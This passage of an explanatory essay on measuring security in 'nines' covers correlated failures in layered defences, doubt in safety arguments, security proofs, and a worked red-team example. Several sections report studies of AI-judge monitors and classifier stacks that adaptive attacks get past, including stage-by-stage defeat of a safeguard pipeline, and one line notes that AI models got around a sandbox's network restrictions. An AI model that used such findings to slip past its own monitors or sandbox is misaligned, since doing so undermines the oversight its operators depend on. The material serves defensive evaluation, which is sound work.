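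This is the average of a product, which generally differs from the product of the averages. The difference between them is the covariance, so

P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies this formula to pairs of intrusion detectors. The covariance is positive when the attacks that tend to beat one layer also tend to beat the other. For three layers, we can treat two of them as a single layer and apply the formula again.

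Suppose one attack in a thousand gets past every layer, perhaps because it looks exactly like a real customer's spending. Each layer independently misses 0.9% of the other attacks, so each layer stops 99% of all attacks.

| Layers | Nines if the layers are independent | Nines if one attack in a thousand defeats every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.97 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 20 | 3.00 |

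With two layers, the product of the miss rates is 0.0001 and the covariance is 0.00098, nearly ten times as large. A third layer adds only 0.03 nines, and seven more add almost nothing.

Testing each layer separately can't reveal the problem, because each layer stops 99% of attacks in both columns. A run of 299 tests also has only a 26% chance of including any hard attacks.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

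Software engineers once hoped to get independent failures by having separate teams write versions of the same program, then running every version on each input and taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

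Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on 702 inputs, which gives it 3.2 nines. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, while about 126 such inputs would be expected if the versions failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

The benefit of a second layer of defence depends on how often both layers fail together. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average pair of program versions failed together on 13 of the million inputs, compared with 0.36 if their failures were independent. Adding a second version therefore gained 1.7 nines on average, about half of the 3.3 expected under independence.

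The gain also depended heavily on which versions were paired. Version 20 failed 936 times, 325 of them together with version 3 but only three together with version 6, so the first pair has 3.5 nines and the second has 5.5. Version 3 failed about twice as often as version 6, but that explains only 0.3 of the two-nine difference.

Many of the shared failures came from programmers independently making the same mistake. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. The common faults appeared in versions from both universities, so they weren't simply the result of one department's teaching.

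Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application, and their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. More recent results are similar. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that majority votes among three and five AI-written versions achieved only 43% and 44%, respectively, of the reliability gain that independent failures would give. When a single model wrote all the versions, the figure was below 30%.

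### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that versions can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. They define θ(x) as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x, which measures how hard x is to handle correctly. If two versions come from programmers picked at random, the chance that both fail on the next input is

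(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, one version's failure suggests that the input was hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too. Versions written by independent teams therefore don't fail independently. In Knight and Leveson's data, the excess over the product accounts for about 97% of the failures that an average pair shared.

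Littlewood (1996) describes an extreme case with emergency pumps in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. If all pumps of one type fail in 10% of operating conditions and all work in the rest, a system with two such pumps is exactly as likely to fail as a system with one.

### Layers around an AI model

Many developers surround AI models with several safeguards. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run, using 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. One safeguard was a fixed set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were AI models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these judges,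 close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

This suggests that adding a different kind of mechanism can help more than adding another judge. Yang cautions that although the data showed no detectable dependence between the rules and the judges, this doesn't establish that they are independent. Nobody was adapting attacks to the safeguards. The rules also missed 53% of a collection of actions from areas they weren't written for.

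In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around an older open-weight model and used adaptive automated attacks to seek answers to 100 harmful requests. The strongest safeguard, a separate model that classifies requests and answers, let through 3% on its own. All seven together let through 2.3%, a difference too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. Without the classifier, the best single safeguard let through 65% and all six together let through 57%, so the other five added about 0.05 nines.

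One reason was that two of the layers blocked none of 800 attack prompts. Another was that some requests were harder to block than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. How easily the unprotected model complied with each request accounted for 71% of the association between the safeguards other than the classifier, but only 34% on a model that refused more readily.

The full stack also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the unprotected model. So extra layers can make a system much less useful while adding hardly any security.

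### What an attacker adds

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses a common picture of layered defence, in which each layer is a slice of Swiss cheese and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Holes in random places rarely line up, but an attacker can look for a place where they do.

In the covariance formula, P(x) describes the mix of attacks, which the attacker chooses. The example with one hard attack in a thousand gives three nines only while hard attacks remain that rare. An attacker who discovers what the hard attacks have in common can send only those, and the system then has no nines against that attacker. Layers that look independent in one test can therefore be strongly dependent in use.

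Littlewood and Strigini's example is the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find one another's addresses. If an attacker has to guess a separate key for each server, 13 servers take about 13 times as much work as one. If all 13 share a programming flaw, the extra servers add hardly any work. If breaking into one server lets the attacker corrupt the whole set, adding servers makes the set less secure. For example, if each of the 13 servers independently had three nines, the probability that none is broken into would be only 1.9 nines.

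Attackers can also beat layers one at a time if they can tell which one stopped them. A combination lock with three wheels of 100 positions each has a million combinations, and an attacker may have to try them all if the lock gives no feedback until it opens. If each wheel clicks at the right position, 300 tries are always enough, because the tries for each wheel add instead of multiplying. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite an experiment in which McKenzie and colleagues defeated a pipeline of AI safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence. An owner can make this harder by giving the same response whichever layer blocks a request.

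Other attacks avoid the layers altogether. If one attack in 500 comes through a bribed employee who can move money directly, the payment company has at most 2.7 nines, even if its three layers are perfect. Similarly, the models that couldn't escape from Perplexity's virtual machine still got around its network restrictions.

### When layers do multiply

Detection can restore some of the multiplication. Suppose each wrong position on the clicking lock has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack. An attacker has about a 10% chance of getting past each wheel, and so about a 0.1% chance of getting past all three. The alarm gives the lock three nines, one per wheel, when it would otherwise have none. As with any limit on retries, the protection disappears if the attacker can practise elsewhere.

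Owners can also choose layers whose weaknesses differ. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions developed by deliberately different methods, and shows that such diversity lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. The covariance can be negative, and two layers then do better than independence predicts.

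Suppose half of all attacks use stolen passwords and half exploit programming mistakes. A detector misses 1% of the password attacks and 19% of the others, so it misses 10% overall. A second detector could have the same miss rates, or the reverse (19% of the password attacks and 1% of the others). Multiplying the overall miss rates gives two nines for either pair. But if misses are independent within each type of attack, the pair with the same miss rates has 1.7 nines and the pair with reversed rates has 2.7.

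The complementary pair also holds up better when attackers change their methods. If they switch entirely to exploiting programming mistakes, the similar pair falls to 1.4 nines while the complementary pair stays at 2.7. Even if the detectors' misses aren't independent, a pair can't miss a type of attack more often than the detector that is better at catching it, so the complementary pair has at least two nines for any mix of the two types. To find such pairs, Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately on each category of attack instead of using an overall average.

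Diversity between ordinary commercial products can help too. The survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) describes a study which found that the same exploit couldn't compromise the different web-server components it examined. But *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) used a mathematical model and found that assuming that vulnerabilities are independent overstates how much work diversity creates for an attacker.

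### How much multiplication the evidence supports

One form of multiplication is always valid:

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(detector misses, given that the filter missed)

To measure how many nines a detector adds to a filter, testers have to try it on attacks that have already beaten the filter. If it misses a share c of those, it adds −log₁₀(c) nines. In Yang's data, one AI judge missed 29 of the 59 actions that another had missed, so it added 0.3 nines. The same judge missed only 7 of the 75 actions that the rules had missed, so it added 1.0 nines to the rules. For hardware, Littlewood cites data in which 7% to 40% of failures had a common cause that also disabled the other channels. At those rates, a second channel adds between 0.4 and 1.2 nines.

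The payment company could claim one extra nine if its fraud detector stopped 29 out of 29 attacks that had beaten the filter. With a filter that misses 1% of attacks, finding those 29 by random testing would take about 2,900 attempts, nearly as many as the 2,995 clean tests needed to show three nines for the pair directly. Testing the layers separately saves work only if a skilled team can produce attacks that beat the filter with less effort than random testing, and those attacks must resemble the ones real attackers would use. If each layer's failure rate is estimated with 95% confidence, the product of the two rates is guaranteed only 90% confidence.

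A better score for one layer does not by itself justify a higher reliability claim for the whole system. Yang added a set of cloud-computing rules that cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

The whole stack still needs testing as one system, because layers can interfere with one another. Alotaibi and Ahmed used results from attacks on each safeguard separately to estimate that their six weaker safeguards together would let through 47% of harmful requests, but they measured 57%. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that measuring dependence directly from a system's operation runs into the same limits as measuring its overall reliability. A few thousand representative attacks on the whole stack could support three nines per attack for the payment company, but the other three nines would still depend on assuming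 that the layers fail independently.

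## How doubt about the argument limits the claim

The payment company's claim of six nines depended on its three layers failing independently. That assumption could be wrong, the threat model could omit a route of attack, or the arithmetic could contain an error. Such mistakes are usually far more likely than one in a million, so they can matter more than the risk the company calculated.

### Adding the doubt to the risk

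A calculated probability of failure applies only if the argument behind it is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). Let X be the failure, and let A mean that the argument is sound. The total probability of failure is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that its argument is unsound, and that the system would then have a 10% chance of failing. The total is

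0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

which is three nines. If the company knows nothing about how the system would do in that case, it has to allow for certain failure. The total is then 0.01, or two nines. The table repeats the calculation for other claims, always with 1% doubt about the argument.

| Nines claimed | Nines supported, if an unsound argument leaves a 10% risk | Nines supported, if nothing is known about that case |
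|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The doubt hardly affects a claim of two nines, but beyond four, further calculated nines add almost nothing to the reliability that can be claimed. Even an argument that failure is impossible would set only the first term to zero.

An unsound argument can also overstate a risk. But if the claimed probability is one in a million, the true probability can be at most one in a million lower, though it could be much higher.

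In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) reach the same limit from an assessor's doubt about the claim itself. Suppose an assessor claims that a system's failure probability is below y, and puts the chance that this claim is wrong at x. In the worst case, the system fails with probability y if the claim is true and always fails if it is false, so the overall failure probability is x + y − xy, which can't be smaller than x. An assessor who claims four nines and wants to rely on three therefore has to be 99.91% sure of the claim.

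Something similar happened at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported the original target of four nines for the primary protection system, and the regulators accepted three nines instead (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011, *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*). Giving up a nine is a sensible response to doubt, but under the worst-case formula it is enough only if the doubt about the fourth nine is below 0.1%, and nobody had put a number on that doubt. Extensive testing after the plant got its license did support three nines.

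AI developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. These often end in a yes-or-no claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how much confidence such a claim deserves.

### Theory, model and calculation

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues recommend estimating the doubt about each.

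Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because his theory was incomplete. He calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

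The payment company could make all three kinds of mistake. The mathematical problem behind its encryption might be easier than cryptographers think, its threat model might omit bribed employees, or its spreadsheet might contain a wrong formula. If T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculations are good enough, the probability that the argument is sound is

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

With values of 99.9%, 99% and 99.5%, the argument has a 98.4% chance of being sound, leaving a doubt of 1.6%. Most of that doubt is about the model, so asking an outsider what the threat model omits would help more than rechecking the arithmetic.

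Attackers make model errors more dangerous, because a thief who learns that the threat model omits bribed employees will try to bribe one. The 10% risk in the example may therefore be too low when someone is trying to cause the failure.

### Where the 1% could come from

Any argument might be wrong, including the argument about how likely the first one is to be wrong. Taken far enough, this reasoning seems to discredit every claim, but the problem is less serious because people can estimate the 1%, at least roughly, instead of making it up.

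One way to estimate the chance that an argument is flawed is to count how often similar arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share with serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff have strong reasons to be careful, yet studies suggest they get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

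Another way to estimate the chance that an argument is flawed is to add up the chance of a mistake in each step. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator, used about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. The analysis did have a flaw, which two other researchers noticed after the accelerator had run for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so a flaw in the argument doesn't necessarily mean the system is dangerous.

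The estimated chance that an argument is unsound depends on which arguments count as similar. For a new defense against adversarial examples, an estimate of 1% would be much too low, since researchers broke all thirteen defenses they examined in 2020. A low estimate also needs a long track record. By the zero-failure bound, a team would need 299 arguments that all turned out to be sound to show that fewer than 1% of its arguments are unsound, and about three million to show that fewer than one in a million are.

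Often nobody has recorded how frequently "proved" properties turn out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers don't collect these figures.

A second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being unsound, both are unsound only 0.01% of the time. An owner who knows nothing about how secure the system would be in that case can then claim four nines instead of two. A safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used this approach to address the fear that the machine might create a black hole. It argued that black holes would decay, that those that didn't could not lose their electric charge, and that the survival of dense stars ruled out the remaining dangerous cases.

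Arguments can fail together for the same reasons as layers of defense. If two arguments rely on the same threat model, both miss whatever it omits. *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) describes a model that combines testing with formal verification. In that model, adding a second favorable argument sometimes failed to raise confidence. In one case, more than 17,000 tests without a failure lowered confidence in a claim from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a long run without a failure cast doubt on the test itself.

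Ord and colleagues also apply this doubt to their own method. Suppose the method raises an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. A reader who gives the method only a 10% chance of being right should still put the probability at about one in ten million, which is 100 times the original figure.

### The probability of perfection

Testing supports a claim about how often a program fails on a particular mix of inputs. A proof that the program never fails covers every input, if the proof is correct and the program runs as the proof assumes. The proof therefore supports a claim about the program's probability of perfection (the chance that it never fails) rather than its failure rate.

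A perfect program, in this sense, never has a critical failure however long people use it. It may still be slow or ugly. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, relate this probability to the chance of getting through T uses without a failure:

P(no failure in T uses) = P(perfect) + P(faulty) × P(no failure in T uses | faulty)

The second term can't be negative, so the chance of surviving any number of uses is at least the probability of perfection. Bertolino and Strigini imagine a critical system in a million cars that each make 300 trips a year for ten years, or three billion trips in total. With nine nines of reliability per trip, the system has only a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure. A 99% probability of perfection would give it at least a 99% chance.

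A perfect program is especially valuable against attackers because it works no matter who chooses the inputs. If the payment company were 99% sure that its program had no flaw like the one bad transaction number in a billion, it would have two nines against everyone, including attackers with unlimited retries.

A high probability of perfection is plausible only for very simple programs, or for a narrow class of failures that somebody has rigorously excluded. Bishop and colleagues expect experts to be more comfortable saying that a simple program might be completely correct than saying that a complex one has flaws but almost never fails.

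A 99% probability that a program is perfect doesn't show how often the program would fail if it were imperfect. The guidance system of the first Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, so a single realistic test would have revealed it. Bertolino and Strigini therefore recommend realistic testing even for programs that are probably perfect.

### Multiplying by the chance of imperfection

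Littlewood and Rushby show in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012) that multiplying probabilities can still be valid when one of two layers might be perfect.

They consider a safety system with two channels, either of which can shut down a machine when necessary. Channel A is complex, and testing shows that it fails on a share p_A of demands. Channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, with a probability p_B that it isn't. The derivation is short:

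1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail.
2. Channel B can fail only if it is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
3. The chance of a system failure is therefore at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands, so its imperfection doesn't make A more likely to fail on this one.

The probability of system failure is therefore at most

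p_A × p_B

If layer A has three nines per demand and layer B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system has at least five nines. The covariance between the layers disappears because B's imperfection, unlike a failure, doesn't vary from one demand to the next.

The result requires that "perfect" mean free of critical failures, rather than faithful to a written specification that may itself be wrong, and that the channels share as little equipment as possible. If testing reveals a fault in channel B, the claim of perfection no longer holds, and Littlewood and Rushby would replace the whole channel.

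The derivation also treats p_A and p_B as known numbers, whereas an assessor has only beliefs about them. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the designers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby cover such shared causes by adding a term C, the probability that something defeats both, which gives a cautious total of

C + p_A × p_B

They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value for C. With the figures above, the total is 0.00002, or 4.7 nines. Lowering both p_A and p_B to 0.0001 would bring their product to eight nines, but C would still limit the system to about five.

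In 2005, one mistaken idea defeated both a system and its backup on an Airbus A340. Two engines stopped for lack of fuel although other tanks held plenty. The computer managing the fuel couldn't transmit its commands, but the aircraft still rated it as the healthier of its two fuel computers. A separate system monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft blocked its warnings unless both computers had failed.

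An attacker can invalidate the fourth step of the derivation. Suppose the payment company backs up its fraud detector with a short program that blocks transfers to accounts the customer hasn't approved. The detector misses 1% of campaigns, and the short program has a 1% chance of containing a flaw. Multiplying these probabilities gives four nines. But a gang that discovers the flaw has more reason to work on the detector. If that effort raises its chance of beating the detector to 10%, the system has only three nines. The company should therefore measure p_A against attackers who know how to get past the short program.

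### What security proofs cover

A security proof applies to a formal model of a system and its attackers. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) point out in *BP* that a real attack can't refute a valid proof, but it can show that the model doesn't match the world. A proof narrows the doubt to its assumptions, so an owner who wants to use it to claim a number of nines has to estimate how likely those assumptions are to hold against an attacker who looks for exceptions.

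The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart). Its developers proved that the kernel's C code does what an abstract specification requires. Murray and van Oorschot quote one of the developers, Gerwin Klein, who said in 2009 that the proof ruled out 7,500 lines of C as places for an attacker to look.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what is left. On ARM processors, this includes about 340 lines of code in a lower-level language and about 1,200 lines that start the system. The proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. People can review a list this short, which is a considerable gain over reviewing the whole kernel.

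The proof that secrets don't leak between programs doesn't cover what one program can infer from how long operations take, so an attacker can still exploit timing. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes work to extend the proof to timing. This requires processors that can clear certain internal memory on command. The mainstream chips that researchers tested couldn't clear all of it, but an experimental processor now can. Sison adds that nobody has yet proved that the kernel behaves as its reference manual leads programmers to expect.

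Many people have taken seL4's proofs to mean more than they do. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project explains in its FAQ that the proofs don't guarantee this.

In cryptography, a proof called a reduction shows how to turn any successful attack on a scheme into a solution to a mathematical problem, so nobody can break the scheme unless the problem can be solved. The guarantee for the scheme may be weaker than the assumption about the problem. Suppose attackers with a given budget have at most a 2⁻⁸⁰ chance of solving the problem, which is 24 nines. If the reduction loses a factor of 2⁴⁰, their chance of breaking the scheme could be as high as 2⁻⁴⁰, so the proof guarantees only 12 nines.

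A reduction assumes that some problem is hard, and an attacker can break the scheme by solving that problem. Castryck and Decru broke SIKE this way, without refuting its designers' reduction. Most reductions also assume that the attacker sees only the scheme's intended outputs, so they don't cover software that leaks the key in some other way.

Certified robustness is a guarantee for classifiers, such as programs that label photographs. A certificate states that no change to a particular image below a certain size can change its label. One method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image and uses the label that the classifier gives most often. If a share p of noisy copies gets that label, the certificate covers changes up to size

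R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, R is 0.5.

The certificate assumes that changes to the image will be small, and an attacker can violate that assumption. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel's brightness. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel of a black-and-white photograph from black to white is a change of size 1, which is already outside the certificate. A sticker or a slight rotation usually changes the image by much more. The certified label may also have been wrong from the start. And because the tester has to estimate p from a sample, a certificate at 99.9% confidence guarantees at most three nines, even against small changes.

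### Backup claims

A system may lack most of the nines claimed for it if the argument for them is unsound, so its owner should find out how few it might have. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, presented at a workshop in June 2025, Strigini recommended making a backup claim, a weaker bound that would hold even if the main claim were wrong. For example, an engineer might claim seven nines but add that other facts would support four even if the argument for seven were unsound.

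Strigini illustrates the need with a hypothetical record of certified airliners. If 90% of new models have an accident probability of at most one in ten million per flight, but 10% turn out to have one in a hundred, a passenger on a new model accepts a risk of about

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or three nines instead of seven. Flights without unpleasant surprises then gradually reduce the doubt.

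The table shows how a backup claim changes this process for an owner who is 99% sure of six nines per demand. It gives the worst case under conservative Bayesian inference after a number of demands without a failure. The last column assumes the owner is also certain of at least three nines.

| Demands without a failure | Nines supported, no backup claim | Nines supported, backup claim of three nines |
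|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The backup claim adds three nines on the first day and nothing after about a thousand demands. By then, the system's record of no failures has made failure rates above one in a thousand so unlikely that ruling them out no longer helps. This matches Strigini's general result that a backup claim limits the early risk but later stops helping.

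Certainty about the backup is a lot to ask. Suppose the payment company backs up its claim of six nines with a claim of three nines, based on tests of the whole stack. It is 99% sure of the main claim, and 95% sure that the backup would hold if the main claim were false. The initial worst case is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0095 × 0.001 + 0.0005 × 1 ≈ 0.0005

which is 3.3 nines. That is still 1.3 more than the company would have without a backup. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the 0.05% chance that both claims are false.

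An untested record does little to reduce the doubt, so a company that capable attackers have ignored may need its backup claim for years.

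## From test results to a stated claim: a worked example

Suppose the payment company keeps the cryptographic key that authorizes its transfers in a separate system, the vault. A partner bank asks how secure the vault is. The company mainly worries about skilled outsiders who would spend up to 200 expert hours trying to extract the key. It hires twenty teams, gives each 200 hours and the access such an outsider would have, and doesn't let them share notes. All twenty teams fail to extract the key.

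As a positive control, each team also attacks a copy of the vault that has a planted weakness. The teams do not know which of their two targets is the copy. Sixteen of the twenty teams break their copies.

### One in 100 trillion, or one in seven

The control suggests that a team finds a planted weakness 80% of the time. If the vault had a weakness of the same kind, and each team independently had an 80% chance of finding it, the chance that all twenty would miss it is

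0.2²⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴

or one in 100 trillion. Sixteen successes out of twenty are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 60%. Even then, the chance of twenty misses would be only about one in 90 million.

These figures assume that one team's miss doesn't make another's more likely. The control can't confirm this, because each copy faced only one team. Perhaps sixteen of the planted weaknesses were easy enough for any team and four were too hard for all of them. Twenty teams would then be no better than one at finding a weakness like those four. The company can check by sending four new teams against the four unbroken copies. If any team has an 80% chance against any copy, the new teams should break about three, with only a 0.16% chance of breaking none. If they do break three, the company has extremely strong evidence that the vault contains no weakness of the planted kinds,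 though 14 nines would still be an exaggeration.

The bank wants to know how a new attacker would fare, whatever weakness that attacker uses. For this question each campaign is one trial, and the zero-failure bound for twenty trials is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

That is about one in seven, or just under 0.9 nines. If five such attackers try in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds could be as high as 53%.

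| Highest chance of a breach per campaign | Failed campaigns needed, 95% confidence | Expert hours | Highest chance of a breach in a year with five campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.9% (0.9 nines) | 20 | 4,000 | 53% |
| 10% (1 nine) | 29 | 5,800 | 41% |
| 1% (2 nines) | 299 | 59,800 | 4.9% |
| 0.1% (3 nines) | 2,995 | 599,000 | 0.5% |

Two nines would take about 60,000 hours of work, or 30 years full-time for one person, and cost about $9 million at $150 an hour. 299 automated campaigns would cost about $50,000 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's simulated network. But with a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same model, the design effect means that no number of runs would count as more than ten independent campaigns.

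### Why the weaker number governs

An attacker may use a kind of weakness that the company didn't think to plant. The company planted only kinds it knew about, and it had probably already looked for those in the vault. Suppose the vault has a weakness of some other kind, which a 200-hour campaign finds one time in ten. Twenty campaigns would all miss it 12% of the time. The control's result would be the same whether or not this weakness existed.

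The 13.9% bound does cover it, because a team could have succeeded by any route within the threat model. The company should therefore give the bank this number, along with the control to show that the teams were competent.

Design evidence can improve the claim a little. Suppose a review of the vault's design makes an assessor 90% sure that a 200-hour campaign has at most a 1% chance of success. By the same worst-case Bayesian method that saved tests for accidental failures, the assessor's confidence in one nine after twenty failed campaigns is at least

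0.9 × 0.99²⁰ / (0.9 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9²⁰) ≈ 98%

Eight failed campaigns would have been enough for 95% confidence. An assessor who was only 50% sure of the design would reach 87% confidence after all twenty campaigns, which is too low to claim one nine at 95%.

The method adds much less support to a claim of two nines. An assessor who is 90% sure of three nines before testing is only about 92% sure of two nines afterward, because even a system just short of two nines would usually survive twenty campaigns. Nearly all the support for the two-nines claim would come from the design review.

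A proof that the vault's program never reveals the key could almost rule out one route of attack. It wouldn't cover a stolen administrator's password or a tampered chip, so the bound for the whole vault would stay at 13.9% until the company had better evidence about those. The next twenty teams could spend all their hours on the routes the proof doesn't cover.

### The claim in full

| Part of the claim | Wording |
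|---|---|
| Threat model | Outsiders who spend up to 200 expert hours, with a customer's access, the public documentation and any AI tool on general sale, but no help from employees |
| Breach | The attacker obtains the key, whether or not the company notices |
| Unit | One campaign against version 4.2 of the vault |
| Bound | At most a 13.9% chance of a breach |
| Confidence | 95%, from 20 campaigns without a breach between September and November 2026; the same teams broke 16 of 20 copies with planted weaknesses |
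| Assumptions | Real attackers are no more capable than the teams; the campaigns were independent; a team that obtained the key would have reported it; customers use the version that the teams attacked |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027 |
| Events that void it earlier | Anyone changes the vault's code or configuration; anyone extracts the key or shows how to; a new AI tool breaks planted copies that the teams couldn't; the key comes to protect much more money |

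The company should give the yearly figure of 53% separately, because it depends on a guess about how many attackers will come.

The company set the expiry date at six months because attackers' tools improve quickly. No formula gives the right period. A shorter one would be safer but would mean paying for new campaigns more often.

A competitor that had run no tests could also advertise its vault as "never breached", which sounds much better than "at most 13.9%". Even if each attack had a 13.9% chance of succeeding, the highest the bound allows, the vault would have a 47% chance of remaining unbreached in a year with five such attacks. The phrase also has no expiry date. The bank can dispute any row of the table, for example by asking for the teams' qualifications or by pointing out that its main worry is a bribed employee.

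### How much risk other industries accept

Whether 13.9% is good enough depends on how much risk the bank will tolerate, which the tests can't determine. Some industries have standards that specify how much risk is acceptable.

| Standard | Target | Nines as written | Approximate nines per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bridge design code (AASHTO) | 0.023% chance of failure in 75 years | 3.6 per lifetime | 5.5 |
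| Civil aircraft, catastrophic failures | One in a billion per flight hour | 9 per hour | 5.5, at 3,000 hours a year |
| DNA-damaging impurities in medicines (ICH M7) | One extra cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime | 5 per lifetime | 6.8 |

The bridge and aircraft targets are almost the same when both are stated per year, though they look more than five nines apart before that conversion. Other targets are relative, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal that a power plant add no more than 0.1% to its neighbors' existing risk of accidental death.

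All these targets are far beyond what the vault's tests can show. In 1978, engineers calculated that if a power cut disabled the device that steadied Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper, a storm of a strength seen about once in 16 years could topple the building. That is 1.2 nines per year, and crews hurriedly welded reinforcements onto the frame at night. The vault's 53% is an upper limit, not an estimate, and a stolen key would do less harm than a collapsed tower, but the company can't rule out a yearly chance of failure much higher than the one that alarmed those engineers.

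Bridge designers reach 5.5 nines by using the known strength of steel and long records of traffic and wind, not by counting bridges that haven't collapsed. Traffic and wind also aren't directed at the weakest joint, as an attack would be. The vault's owner has no comparable record of attackers. If the bank would accept one breach in a hundred years and expected five campaigns a year, the company would need 1,491 failed campaigns, or nearly 300,000 expert hours, to show that the vault met this target.

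Another approach comes from British safety practice, which requires an operator to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The payment company could list the measures it considered, such as splitting the key between two vaults, and give its reasons for rejecting any of them. The bank could check those reasons, although they wouldn't show that the remaining risk is small.

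### What security vendors will promise

Cloud and network providers routinely sign service-level agreements, contracts that promise a certain uptime and compensation if the provider misses it. TechCentral.ie's *Why can’t security have SLAs?* (2017) asked vendors whether they would do the same for security. Danny Allan of the backup company Veeam couldn't think what parameters to apply. Alton Kizziah of Kudelski Security, which monitors clients' systems for attacks, said guaranteeing 100% security would be impossible and disingenuous.

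Kizziah's objection applies only to a promise of 100%, and sensible vendors don't promise 100% uptime either. A better reason for refusing to promise a level of security is that the customer couldn't tell whether the vendor had kept the promise. Both sides can time an outage, but if a vendor promised a 99% chance of no breach this year, the customer would see only whether a breach happened, and one breach could be bad luck.

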